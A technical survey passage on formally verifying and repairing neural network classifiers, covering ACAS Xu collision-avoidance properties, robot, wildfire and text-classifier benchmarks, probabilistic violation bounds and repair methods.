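Excusing a violation can be reasonable, since engineers often discover what they want only when they see a requirement fail. But the excuse is a claim about the network, and a verifier could check it. If the bias towards repetition is the reason, the natural replacement for property 2 is that the network must issue either clear of conflict or its previous advisory when a slow intruder is more than ten miles away. This has the same form as property 8. Without such a replacement, the proof shows only that the network breaks the original rule, not that its behaviour in the box is acceptable.

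### ReluVal and property 7

ReluVal settled property 7 in 9,240 seconds (about two and a half hours). It finished property 1 on all 45 networks in about four hours, including the four on which Reluplex had timed out. Property 8 took 40 seconds and property 10 took 11.

The ReluVal paper gives the time for property 7 but not whether the property holds. Its statement that ReluVal can provide formal guarantees for all fifteen properties tested (the original ten and five new ones) can't mean that all fifteen hold, because properties 2 and 8 already had counterexamples.

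Property 7 is false because, for at least one input, the network issues a strong-turn advisory that the property forbids. *UR4NNV* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that two other exact tools refuted the property. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, took 4,847 seconds, and NNV took 13,244 seconds.

That error is hard to find by random search. Liang and colleagues' method explores randomly chosen parts of the set of scores that a network can actually produce, so any violation it finds is real. It found a counterexample to property 8 in about 6 seconds on average, but found none for property 7 in 20 runs of up to a minute each.

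When the method finds no violation, it reports a confidence level that the property holds, based on how many sampled outputs lie within the parts it has explored. This level was around 40% for both property 7, which is false, and property 6, which is true.

Attacks that follow the network's gradients towards a violation can miss errors too. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* compares ReluVal with one such attack, Carlini–Wagner, on 40 false properties of the aircraft networks. ReluVal found counterexamples to all 40. Carlini–Wagner found counterexamples to 24 when it started from 50 different inputs, and to 6 when it started from 10.

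The appendix of the ReluVal paper gives property 9 an angle range of 0.7 to π radians, which puts the intruder on the left or behind. The original range is −0.4 to −0.14, which puts it ahead and to the right. The appendix's range is identical to property 10's, so it may be a copying error. If ReluVal was run with that range, its time of 15,640 seconds for property 9 is for a different requirement.

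### Regions found from data

Engineers chose the boxes for the ten properties by hand. DeepSafe, the method of Gopinath and colleagues, looks for suitable regions automatically. They applied it to one of the 45 networks, starting from about 2.66 million situations whose correct advisory was known:

1. Group situations that are close together, and keep splitting any group that contains more than one correct advisory.
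2. Draw a region around the centre of each group. Its radius is the average distance of the group's members from the centre, which keeps it away from the group's edges.
3. For each wrong advisory, ask Reluplex whether it can score as well as the correct one anywhere in the region.

Ruling out all four wrong advisories proves an always-property, and ruling out only some still proves a never-property for each.

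Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, report proofs for 177 regions. In 125 of them, the network was proved never to issue a wrong advisory. In the other 52, it was proved only never to issue particular wrong advisories. In one region, the network advises "clear of conflict" at every input within a distance of 0.28 from the centre, measured by adding the absolute differences in the five rescaled inputs. A region defined this way has flat sides and is shaped like a diamond rather than a box.

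The 52 partly proved regions don't necessarily contain errors, because Reluplex may have timed out on the remaining advisories. Gopinath and colleagues describe this happening in a smaller run on the 40 groups with the most closely packed data. They proved 18 regions completely safe. In nine others Reluplex ruled out some of the wrong advisories and timed out on the rest, in three it timed out without any result, and in six it found violations.

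The networks' developers advised counting a violation only if the intruder's heading and both speeds matched those of nearby situations that the network handled correctly. Under this rule, two of the six regions had no violations. The other four still had some, including strong turns in the wrong direction. Specialists confirmed that these were real mistakes but considered them small or borderline. As with property 2, the people responsible for the system decided how much a violation mattered only after they had seen it.

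The proportion of safe regions is weak evidence about the network as a whole. The regions in the smaller run were deliberately chosen where data was plentiful and all the known situations nearby had the same correct advisory, which is where a trained network should do best.

### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues explain that the 186 queries in the 2026 competition consist of properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each. Within the time limit, the tools proved the property in 139 queries and refuted it in 47. Three tools each settled every query: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck. Vibecheck's developers wrote it by prompting an AI, a practice called "vibe coding".

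The detailed results number the queries but don't name the properties. If the numbers follow the order in the benchmark's description, one property after another and one network after another, then all 45 queries for property 1 hold and 39 of the 45 for property 2 fail. Liang and colleagues list violations of properties 3 and 4 on three networks each, and of properties 7 and 8 on one each. Together these account for exactly 47:

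| Property | Kind | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | score limit | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | never ranked last | 6 | 39 |
| 3 | never issued | 42 | 3 |
| 4 | never issued | 42 | 3 |
| 7 | neither of two issued | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | one of two issued | 0 | 1 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | always issued | 4 | 0 |

The six failures of properties 3 and 4 are probably not errors in the networks. For property 3, the failures are on N<sub>1,7</sub>, N<sub>1,8</sub> and N<sub>1,9</sub>, the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out when they tested these two properties. The system uses these networks when the previous advisory was clear of conflict and the aircraft won't lose vertical separation for another 60, 80 or 100 seconds. In property 3 the aircraft pass each other in less than a second, and in property 4 the ownship overtakes the intruder in 3 to 9 seconds. Either way, they pass at different altitudes,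 so there is no obvious reason to turn. The competition includes the three networks because Katz and colleagues included them in later work.

Leaving these networks out, 90 of the 186 queries are about which advisory the network issues. The remaining networks pass 88 of them and fail two, one for property 7 and one for property 8. Both properties apply when 100 seconds remain until loss of vertical separation.

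The results for property 2 cast more doubt on the explanation that Katz and colleagues gave. The property fails on 34 of the 36 networks they tested. (They counted 35, but *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* attributes one of their counterexamples, on N<sub>4,2</sub>, to rounding.) It also fails on five networks they hadn't tested, N<sub>1,2</sub> to N<sub>1,6</sub>. The system uses those five when the previous advisory was clear of conflict, so a bias towards repeating that advisory should move it up the ranking. These networks still rank it last somewhere in the box, so their failures must have some other cause.

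Verification has become much faster since 2017. PyRAT proved property 1 on every network in less than 3 seconds each, while Reluplex averaged more than two and a half hours on the 41 networks where it finished. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since the three leading tools all ran on a GPU.

The times also support the suspicion that some networks are harder than others. For property 3, PyRAT needed 3.3 seconds on N<sub>1,1</sub>, about twice as long as on any of the next 26 networks, and seven of the thirteen tools failed to settle that query. Katz and colleagues tested properties 5 and 6 on N<sub>1,1</sub>, which may partly explain the long running times of those two always-properties.

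The time can also depend on whether the property is true. On property 2, α,β-CROWN found each counterexample in about half a second or less, but took between 2 and 13 seconds for each of the six proofs. The gap is wider for simpler tools. SuperSimple, the deliberately basic entrant, found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but completed only 54 of the 139 proofs.

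## The same requirements in fire detection, chatbots and other classifiers

Always-properties and never-properties apply to any network that picks its output from a short list. Researchers have checked them on robots, fire detectors and chatbot filters, using some of the same verifiers they used on the ACAS Xu networks. The biggest difference is that the region can be much harder to describe when the inputs aren't physical quantities.

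### A robot near an obstacle

The system most similar to the aircraft networks is a controller for the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained 780 such controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. Each network has nine inputs: seven distance readings from laser sensors at 30-degree intervals, and the angle and distance to the target. Its three outputs are scores for forward, left and right, and the robot takes the action with the highest score.

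The robot turns on the spot, so only a forward move can cause a collision. The first rule is never to move forward when an obstacle is close ahead. Its box is:

- front sensor reading from 0.135 to 0.185 metres
- the other six readings from 0.2 to 1 metre, which leaves room to turn
- any angle to the target, as long as the target is not already within reach

Two more rules put the obstacle at the front-left or front-right sensor instead. All three are never-properties.

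Every network had a success rate of at least 96% in training, yet 752 of the 780 broke at least one rule:

| Training method | Networks | Broke front rule | Broke front-left rule | Broke front-right rule | Kept all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 | 248 | 259 | 258 | 0 |
| Reinforce | 260 | 254 | 255 | 252 | 4 |
| PPO | 260 | 197 | 196 | 207 | 24 |

The queries usually took seconds. A gradient attack that started from the centre of each box found only 1,421 of the 2,126 violations.

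The proofs are weaker than the rules suggest. Amir and colleagues counted a violation only if forward scored higher than the other actions by a set margin, which they chose to be larger than the gap between the top two scores in 75% of sampled decisions. A network could therefore pass and still drive into an obstacle if forward scored highest by less than that margin. The 752 failures are real, but the number of networks that keep all three rules may be lower than 28.

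A robot that never moves would also satisfy "never forward". To find overly cautious networks, Amir and colleagues searched for the shortest distance to an obstacle at which each network could still select forward. They compared the two networks that passed every test, including three rules against turning endlessly on the spot. One could move forward with an obstacle slightly more than 0.42 metres ahead, while the other never did so when the obstacle was closer than 0.88 metres. The second network satisfies "never forward" over a larger region but is less useful.

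### A fire that blurs or grows stronger

Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, report on an airborne wildfire detector made by Elbit Systems. One network picks out suspicious patches in infrared images. A second network compares each patch with the same spot in an earlier frame and gives a confidence score. The system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers verified the second network, which fits the earlier definitions if we treat the threshold as the fixed score of a second output, "no alarm".

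This network receives two images of 25 by 25 pixels, or 1,250 numbers. Refaeli and colleagues describe how the fire can vary rather than using a box with separate limits for each pixel, which would consist mostly of images that no sensor could produce. A distant new fire is smaller than a pixel, and the sensor's optics spread its light over a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. Four numbers determine what the patch looks like: two for the fire's position within the central pixel, one for intensity, and one for the amount of blur, which differs between sensors.

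The function that the manufacturer supplies to compute the patch contains operations that verifiers don't support, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate it and joined this network to the detector. The result is a single network with four inputs. It turns the four numbers into a patch, inserts the patch into a recorded background without a fire, and computes the score.

The blur requirement is an always-property. The score must stay at or above the threshold for every position, blur and intensity in the box, so that the network always raises the alarm.

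The second requirement, monotonicity, is that a stronger fire signal must never lower the score. It compares the scores at two inputs and doesn't refer to the decision, so it is neither an always-property nor a never-property. Refaeli and colleagues checked a simpler version, in which the signal grows to at most twice its original strength and the score must never fall below its original value. That value is a fixed number, so the requirement becomes a score limit, like property 1 of the ACAS Xu set. The simpler version would miss a score that rises and then falls part of the way back. The paper calls both requirements "consistency properties", though "consistency" also has other meanings.

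They ran α,β-CROWN on each requirement, with a separate query for each background:

| | Blur | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities that vary | position (two numbers), blur, intensity | intensity |
| Proved | 548 | 1,134 |
| Refuted | 212 | 877 |
| Timed out | 1,251 | 0 |
| Average time per proof | 8,014 seconds | 237 seconds |
| Average time per counterexample | 44 seconds | 212 seconds |

Each column adds up to 2,011 queries, although the paper also gives 1,698 as the number of blur queries. The monotonicity queries took 226 seconds on average, and all finished within five minutes. Most of the blur queries reached their four-hour limit. The paper reports an overall average of 2,188 seconds for the blur queries, but this counts each timeout as zero. Counting each timeout as four hours raises the average to about 11,100 seconds, or just over three hours.

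The 212 blur failures are probably more serious than the 877 monotonicity failures. Each blur counterexample describes a fire that the detector would miss against that background, even though earlier simulations had suggested it could detect a fire of that intensity. A monotonicity counterexample may be harmless, because a slightly lower score can still be far above the threshold. If the original signal already triggers the alarm, a monotonicity proof guarantees that every stronger signal up to twice the strength does too.

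The blur proofs depend on the imitation network. Its errors were smaller than the sensor's noise on the samples used to check it, but Refaeli and colleagues have not yet verified it over the whole box. Each proof also covers only one recorded background.

### Classifiers that screen text

Some classifiers decide whether a user's message to a chatbot needs special treatment. Because there are only two possible decisions, "never passed as safe" is the same requirement as "always flagged". Defining the region is difficult because there is no obvious way to draw a box around sentences.

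According to Ladner and colleagues, the safeNLP benchmark in the 2026 competition has two small sentence classifiers. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a human, which EU law requires chatbots to answer truthfully, and the other deals with medical queries. The designers created variants of each relevant sentence by changing letters or words and by having a language model rephrase it. They then converted each variant into an embedding, a list of 30 numbers intended to capture its meaning, and drew the smallest box containing all of them. The classifier must assign every point in the box to the relevant class, which is an always-property.

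The best tools proved the property in 418 of the 1,080 queries and refuted it in the other 662. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, settled every query within the 20-second limit, so computing time isn't the obstacle for these small classifiers.

It is harder to tell what the answers mean for actual sentences. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap in *NLP Verification* (2024), which describes the method behind the benchmark. Usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a box correspond to real sentences, and there is no general way to convert a point back into text. A counterexample may therefore be a point that no sentence can produce, and a proof may cover very few sentences that anyone would type. Smaller boxes are easier to verify but contain fewer new sentences. Boxes fitted to variants of a sentence were easier to verify and contained more new sentences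 than boxes of a fixed width around a single sentence.

A box can also contain sentences that should be classified differently. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a message whose writer likes chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is human. It produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about the chatbot's identity. If that sentence falls inside a verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly treat it as one.

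In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) apply a similar approach to guardrail classifiers, which flag harmful prompts to a language model. They trained three, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier converts a prompt into a long vector and computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant. It then turns the result into a score between 0 and 1 and flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers drew boxes around the vectors of 10,000 toxic prompts, after rotating the axes to make the boxes fit more tightly. The classifier is required to flag every point in each box.

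They verified only the last step, from vector to score, which makes the calculation easy. The score rises with the weighted sum, and an interval bound on that sum is exact because each entry appears only once. The requirement holds if the score is above the threshold at the corner of the box where the sum is lowest.

To find out how well the boxes capture harmful prompts, Kezins and colleagues built them from 9,900 of the toxic prompts and tested them on 100 new harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. Precision measures how well a box keeps out harmless prompts, and recall is the share of new harmful prompts that it contains. With a single box per classifier:

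| Classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 23% |
| GPT-2 | 56% | 83% |

A proof for the Llama box would have covered only about a quarter of the new harmful prompts. The GPT-2 box contained most of them but also many harmless prompts, which a classifier would have to flag to meet the requirement. Using several smaller boxes for Llama raised recall to at most 28% and lowered precision to about 64%.

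Kezins and colleagues attribute Llama's low recall to harmful prompts being widely scattered in its vector space, but the number of dimensions may explain much of it. A new prompt falls outside the box if any entry in its vector is higher or lower than in all 9,900 earlier prompts. The chance of this is about 1 in 5,000 for each entry. Llama's vectors have 4,096 entries and the standard GPT-2's have 768. If the entries were independent, about 44% of new prompts would fall inside the Llama box and 86% inside the GPT-2 box.

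The requirement failed for all three classifiers, whether it was checked over one box or several. It was certain to fail for each single box, because some of the toxic prompts used to build the box scored below 0.07, well under every threshold. These low scores are real errors, but running the classifiers on the prompts was enough to find them.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted probability distributions to the harmful vectors and calculated what share of each distribution the classifier flags. At the standard thresholds, these shares were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. But of 100 actual harmful prompts, Llama flagged all 100, BERT 86 and GPT-2 85. The calculated percentages may therefore depend heavily on how well the distributions fit.

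### Metres, pixels and words

*Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, by Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, uses the same verifier, Venus, to check two networks developed by Boeing. The results show how much the type of input matters.

The first network decides whether an aircraft should abandon a landing because of a vehicle on the ground. Its eight inputs are the position, heading and speed of each. The network was checked on small boxes of inputs, each surrounding one of 50 simulated situations that ended in a collision or 50 that were safe. It had to reject the landing everywhere in a collision box and nowhere in a safe one. With the widest boxes, it passed in 45 of the collision cases and all of the safe ones. Each query took less than a second. Kouvaros and colleagues suspect that some failures come from the boxes, because changing the positions or speeds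 enough can turn a collision into a safe landing. Since the inputs are physical quantities, an engineer can judge whether rejecting the landing would have been right in such a case.

The second network classifies images with 195,075 pixel values. Here the region was every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a given amount. For 20 images, the results were:

| Largest change per pixel value | Proved | Refuted | Timed out at two hours |
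|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they often do, neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary digital image are about 0.004 apart. The first two rows then cover no other image that an ordinary digital camera could record.

Basing a region on a physical change doesn't help much if the region still has separate limits for each pixel. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that derives such limits from the movement of a camera through a room. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, and the resulting regions also contain images that the camera couldn't take from any position.

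The wildfire project avoids this problem by using the physical quantities themselves as inputs, which is possible because the manufacturer can calculate how a small fire appears on its sensor. No comparable formula generates all the ways someone might ask whether a chatbot is human.

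## Measuring and removing violations

When a verifier refutes "never clear of conflict" over a box, it returns a single input at which the network issues that advisory. From that input alone, an engineer can't tell whether the network issues the advisory in a small part of the box or in half of it. The difference matters when deciding whether to repair or discard a network, or when choosing between two networks that both fail.

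### Bounding the violating share

The violating share is the fraction of the box's volume in which the property fails. To bound it, a verifier splits the box as in branch and bound, but doesn't stop at the first counterexample. It sorts the parts into those where the property holds throughout, those where it fails throughout, and those it can't yet decide. If the property holds throughout a fraction H of the box and fails throughout a fraction F, then

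F ≤ violating share ≤ 1 − H

The gap between the two bounds is the undecided fraction, which shrinks as the verifier splits further.

This calculation needs both kinds of proof, whichever property is being measured. To show that "never c" fails throughout a part of the region, the verifier must prove that c wins or ties at every point in it, which is "always c" except that ties are allowed. To show that "always c" fails throughout a part, it must prove that at every point some rival beats or ties c, which is "never c" with the same exception.

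The L, R, C network makes a simple example. L wins when x is negative and R wins when x is positive. If x runs from −1 to 0.5, "never L" therefore fails on exactly two-thirds of the range. Suppose the verifier halves the undecided part each time and can recognise any part where the answer is the same throughout:

| Cuts | Fails throughout | Holds throughout | Violating share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 to 100% |
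| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50 to 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 50 to 75% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 25% | 62.5 to 75% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 31.25% | 62.5 to 68.75% |

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) applies this method with probabilities in place of volumes, so that likely inputs can count for more than unlikely ones. The paper's tool always works next on the undecided boxes with the highest probability, and its bounds are valid whenever the user stops it. On an earlier robustness study of ACAS Xu, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for the tool used in that study, despite running on less powerful hardware.

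Computing the exact share is much harder. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* proves that it is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions. The paper's exact algorithm took more than three hours on networks with two inputs and 64 hidden units, and did not finish within 24 hours on ACAS Xu.

The paper therefore adds a randomised estimate:

1. Sample some violating inputs and cut the box so that about half of them lie on each side.
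2. Keep one side at random, and repeat until the remaining part is small enough for an exact count.
3. Multiply the count by 2 for every cut made.

Each violation has a 50% chance of surviving each cut, even when the cut divides the violations unequally, so the estimate is correct on average. A single run can still produce an estimate that is far too high. The paper takes the lowest estimate from 350 runs, scaled down slightly, as a lower bound that is correct with at least 99% probability. Doing the same for inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper bound on violations.

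The paper reports these bounds for property 2 on five of the ACAS Xu networks, each of which took about four hours. Property 2 only forbids ranking "clear of conflict" last. The lower bounds range from 0.45 to 2.35% of the box and the upper bounds from 3.43 to 5.22%. Property 2 fails on all five networks, but it very probably holds in about 95% of the box or more.

### Probabilistic hulls

Li and colleagues bound the probability of a violation with probabilistic hulls, which are boxes lined up with the input distribution so that their probability is easy to calculate. Their method tries to cut along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs instead of always cutting in the middle:

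1. Take the undecided hull with the highest probability and sample inputs from it.
2. If the sample contains both safe and unsafe inputs, favour those whose scores are close to the boundary.
3. Fit a regression tree, a series of yes-or-no cuts on single inputs, which divides the hull into smaller ones.
4. Use CROWN to check whether each smaller hull is entirely safe, entirely unsafe or undecided.

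They assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution, so situations near the average count for more than extreme ones. Their account of the ACAS Xu experiment doesn't give the average or the spread. The results can't be compared directly with the shares of property 2's box above, or read as failure rates in flight.

The paper reports the probability that a network is safe. Subtracting its bounds from 1 gives these violation probabilities for property 2 (which the paper misdescribes, as noted earlier), alongside those of ProbStar, an older tool based on star sets:

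| Network | Hulls: violation probability | Seconds | ProbStar: violation probability | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N<sub>1,6</sub> | 0.00 to 1.53% | 47 | 0.28 to 6.63% | 316 |
| N<sub>2,2</sub> | 0.84 to 7.59% | 241 | 1.96 to 10.75% | 430 |
| N<sub>2,9</sub> | 0.01 to 4.60% | 249 | 0.03 to 12.04% | 747 |
| N<sub>3,1</sub> | 2.79 to 7.67% | 190 | 3.05 to 8.61% | 274 |
| N<sub>3,6</sub> | 1.78 to 8.50% | 360 | 2.08 to 12.03% | 577 |
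| N<sub>3,7</sub> | 0.01 to 7.64% | 386 | 0.23 to 8.84% | 465 |
| N<sub>4,1</sub> | 0.00 to 3.83% | 155 | 0.10 to 8.50% | 347 |
| N<sub>4,7</sub> | 2.07 to 8.66% | 382 | 2.08 to 12.15% | 436 |
| N<sub>5,3</sub> | 0.00 to 2.66% | 81 | 0.00 to 4.60% | 145 |

The hull method gives the narrower range on all nine networks, but ProbStar is better at proving that violations exist because its lower bound is at least as high on each. Both tools give guaranteed bounds, so a user can combine the better bound from each, which puts N<sub>1,6</sub> between 0.28% and 1.53%.

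The ranges are still wide. On N<sub>3,7</sub>, the hull method places the violation rate somewhere between about 1 in 9,000 inputs and 1 in 13. It ignores any undecided hull with a probability below 1 in 100,000, and this network must have at least 7,600 such hulls. Even so, the bounds are tight enough to rank some networks. For example, N<sub>1,6</sub> certainly violates the property less often than N<sub>3,1</sub>.

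The hull method was also faster on all nine networks, although it ran on a GPU and ProbStar can't. A basic branch-and-bound method timed out after two hours on every network. It always cut the longest side of a box, but Boetius and colleagues report better results from choosing the cut expected to improve the bounds most, so the comparison probably understates what their branch-and-bound method can do.

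### Sampling rare violations

Guaranteed bounds take too much computation for large networks, and the alternative is to sample inputs. Plain sampling works well when violations are common, but if one input in a billion violates the property, a tester needs about three billion random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a method called adaptive multi-level splitting, which approaches a rare event in stages. It needs a number that rises as an input gets closer to violating the property. For "never c", this can be c's margin over its best rival, since the property fails once that margin reaches zero. With the settings they used, the method works as follows:

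1. Draw 10,000 random inputs from the region.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest values, and use the lowest value among them as a threshold.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy around in 1,000 random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches zero.

Each round that keeps a tenth of the inputs divides the estimate by ten. If six such rounds precede a final round in which 30% of the inputs violate the property, the estimated share of violating inputs is 0.1<sup>6</sup> × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million.

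Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already shown that 328 of its 500 properties hold and 172 fail. The method found violations of all 172 and none of the other 328, typically in about three seconds per property. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs took about three minutes per property and missed 8 of the 172.

An estimate of zero does not prove that there are no violations. If there are none, the threshold never reaches zero, so the method stops once its estimate falls below a chosen minimum. It can also miss violations if the margin falls only very close to them. In the three-unit example from the start, the margin is exactly 1 everywhere except in one dip. If that dip were a millionth of the range wide, all 10,000 starting inputs would almost certainly have the same margin, and the method would have no differences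 in margin to guide it to the dip.

### Training with the property as a loss

Training adjusts a network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Flinkow and colleagues add a second term to the loss, which is zero when the property holds and grows as the violation gets worse. The term must be differentiable, at least almost everywhere, so that training can follow its slope down.

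"Never c" says that the first rival beats c, or the second does, and so on. A translation scheme called DL2 turns each comparison into the amount by which it fails, "or" into multiplication and "and" into addition. (An overview table in the paper lists the last two the other way round, but that can't work if zero means "satisfied".) With the lowest score winning, the terms for a single input are:

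- for never c, the product over all rivals j of max(0, s<sub>j</sub> − s<sub>c</sub>)
- for always c, the sum over all rivals j of max(0, s<sub>c</sub> − s<sub>j</sub>)

The product becomes zero as soon as any other advisory's score is as low as c's. Suppose c is clear of conflict, with a score of 1, and the four turns score 2, 3, 4 and 5. The differences from c's score are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the product is 24. Lowering the score of 2 reduces the product four times as fast as lowering the score of 5, so training mostly promotes the turn that is already closest to being issued. Whether that turn is in the right direction depends on the ordinary part of the loss.

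During training, a gradient attack searches the box for the input with the worst violation, and the network is adjusted to reduce both terms. Flinkow and colleagues couldn't test this on ACAS Xu because its training data isn't public. They used a controller for a small gliding drone instead, which outputs one number, the position of the drone's centre of mass. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which the requirement survived an attack, using the best loss for each requirement:

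| Requirement | Ordinary training | With the property loss | Prediction error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| pitch down when far above the path | 34% | 98% | 1.8 |
| intermediate output when close to the path | 0% | 95% | 2.9 |
| pitch up when descending fast towards the path | 0% | 95% | 3.4 |
| output changes smoothly | 0% | 94% | 6.0 |

The improvement is large, but so is the loss of accuracy. All the percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that they come from only 64 test cases. On a network that reads handwritten digits, the share of images that passed a robustness test under attack rose from 0.5% to 92%, while accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.0%. None of these requirements has the "some rival beats c" form, so the experiments don't show how well the product term works.

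Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that such losses give almost no formal guarantee. The attack may miss the worst input, and training may leave the loss small but above zero. A method called ART replaces the attack with guaranteed bounds, so that a loss of zero proves the property. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) reports that ART made all 45 ACAS Xu networks provably safe, but the new networks agreed with the old ones on only about 94% of test inputs. ART's loss may also never reach zero. On the car-collision network, ART guaranteed 481 of the 500 properties.

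### Repair after training

SpecRepair, the method of Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, starts from a trained network that violates a property and retrains it on specific counterexamples. It uses the single number described earlier, which is negative wherever the property fails:

1. Search for the input where this number is lowest. The worst counterexample led to more successful repairs than the first one found.
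2. Add a penalty to the training loss, equal to the size of the violation at that input.
3. Retrain. If the counterexample is still there, double the weight of its penalty and retrain again.
4. Search for new counterexamples and return to step 2 if there are any.
5. When the search finds none, run a verifier. If it finds a counterexample, return to step 2.

The search is fast but can miss violations, so the guarantee comes entirely from the verifier. Most repairs need it only once.

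Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tried 36 repairs on the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of three hours each. Lacking the training data, they trained and tested on random inputs labelled by the original network. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that network:

| Method | Repaired | Median accuracy | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 of 36 | 99.5% | 573 |
| nRepair | 29 of 36 | 87.6% | 10 |
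| DL2 | 3 of 36 | 93.4% | 10,841 |

nRepair sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network, while DL2 is the property loss from the previous section. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues blame DL2's poor result partly on its fixed choice of ordinary loss and the lack of a stopping rule, so it may not reflect what a property loss can achieve.

Every successful repair was for property 2. No tool repaired any of the other three cases, which were property 7, property 8, and a combination of five properties that included property 8. Failures of properties 7 and 8 are the most likely to be real errors in the advisory, so the high success rate is weak evidence that the tools can make the repairs that matter most.

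The repair also makes a surprisingly large change, even at 99.5% accuracy. Property 2's box takes up about one five-thousandth of the input space. If the test inputs were spread evenly over that space, the repaired network issues a different advisory in a volume about 25 times that of the box, although meeting property 2 never requires changing the advisory. The final verification covers only the properties included in the repair, so an engineer has to verify all the others again.

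The method does work on always-properties elsewhere. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues successfully repaired all 100 local robustness failures they tried, one at a time, on a digit-reading network that was 97.8% accurate. The network's median accuracy after a repair was 96.0%. When they repaired ten failures at once, the median fell to 93.1%.

### A layer that corrects the scores

Leino and colleagues leave the network unchanged and add a layer after it. The layer can enforce any requirement on the order of the scores, which covers all the ACAS Xu properties except property 1, the score limit. For each input, the layer works as follows:

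1. Find all the boxes that contain the input, and collect their requirements. If the scores already meet them, return the scores unchanged.
2. Otherwise, list the ways of meeting all the requirements at once. "Never clear of conflict" can be met in four ways, one for each turn that might beat it.
3. Try first the ways that keep the network's winner. Discard any that contain a circle, such as a beating b and b beating a.
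4. Rearrange the existing scores among the advisories to fit the chosen order.

Suppose clear of conflict is forbidden in a box, but the network gives it a score of 1, weak left a score of 2, and the other turns higher scores. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, so the layer can swap the scores of clear of conflict and weak left to make the system issue weak left.

Leino and colleagues prove that the corrected output meets all the requirements at every input where this is possible, whatever the network's weights, so no verifier has to analyse the network. They also prove that the correction keeps the network's winning advisory whenever the requirements allow it. If the requirements always permit the right advisory, the layer therefore never changes a right answer to a wrong one.

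On the ACAS Xu networks, the layer kept accuracy at 100%, again measured as agreement with the original network, on 5,000 random inputs per network. Enforcing property 2 could not have lowered accuracy, because clear of conflict can move up from last place without changing the top-ranked advisory. Correcting a violation of property 7 or 8 does change the top-ranked advisory, but the test inputs included no such violation. Property 7 applies to the entire input range of one network, so probably less than 0.06% of that range violates it. That would explain why counterexamples are so hard to find by random search.

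The layer added 0.26 milliseconds per input, which made each prediction up to eight times slower. This delay is negligible for a system that issues one advisory per second, although it was measured on a powerful GPU, not a flight computer. The extra time hardly depends on network size. It was 0.77 milliseconds for an image classifier with 1 million parameters and 0.82 milliseconds for one with 24 million.

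When the layer enforces "always strong right", the system issues strong right everywhere in the box, regardless of the network's scores. Enforcing "never clear of conflict" still relies on the network to determine which turn replaces the forbidden advisory, even though the network has just made a mistake.

The "safety net" that Christensen and colleagues describe takes the replacement advisory from a better source, the original lookup table. The system first checks whether the input falls in one of a set of stored boxes. If so, it returns the table's entry, and otherwise it runs the network. In an earlier study of the horizontal advisories, the network still took up most of the memory, even with the stored entries included.

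### Conflicting requirements

Where two boxes overlap, the correcting layer applies both requirements. On N<sub>1,9</sub>, for example, property 7 rules out strong turns and property 3 rules out "clear of conflict", so only weak left and weak right remain in the overlap.

If no order of the scores meets all the requirements, the layer abstains and returns no advisory. Leino and colleagues prove that it abstains only in such cases. In their example, one requirement applies for x ≤ 0.5 and the opposite one for x ≥ 0.5, so the two conflict only at x = 0.5. Abstaining is a poor outcome for an unmanned aircraft, however small the overlap, and they consider it unacceptable to stop the computation in flight.

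Retraining and repair have no way round a conflict either. The loss never reaches zero, and the repair loop runs until it times out.

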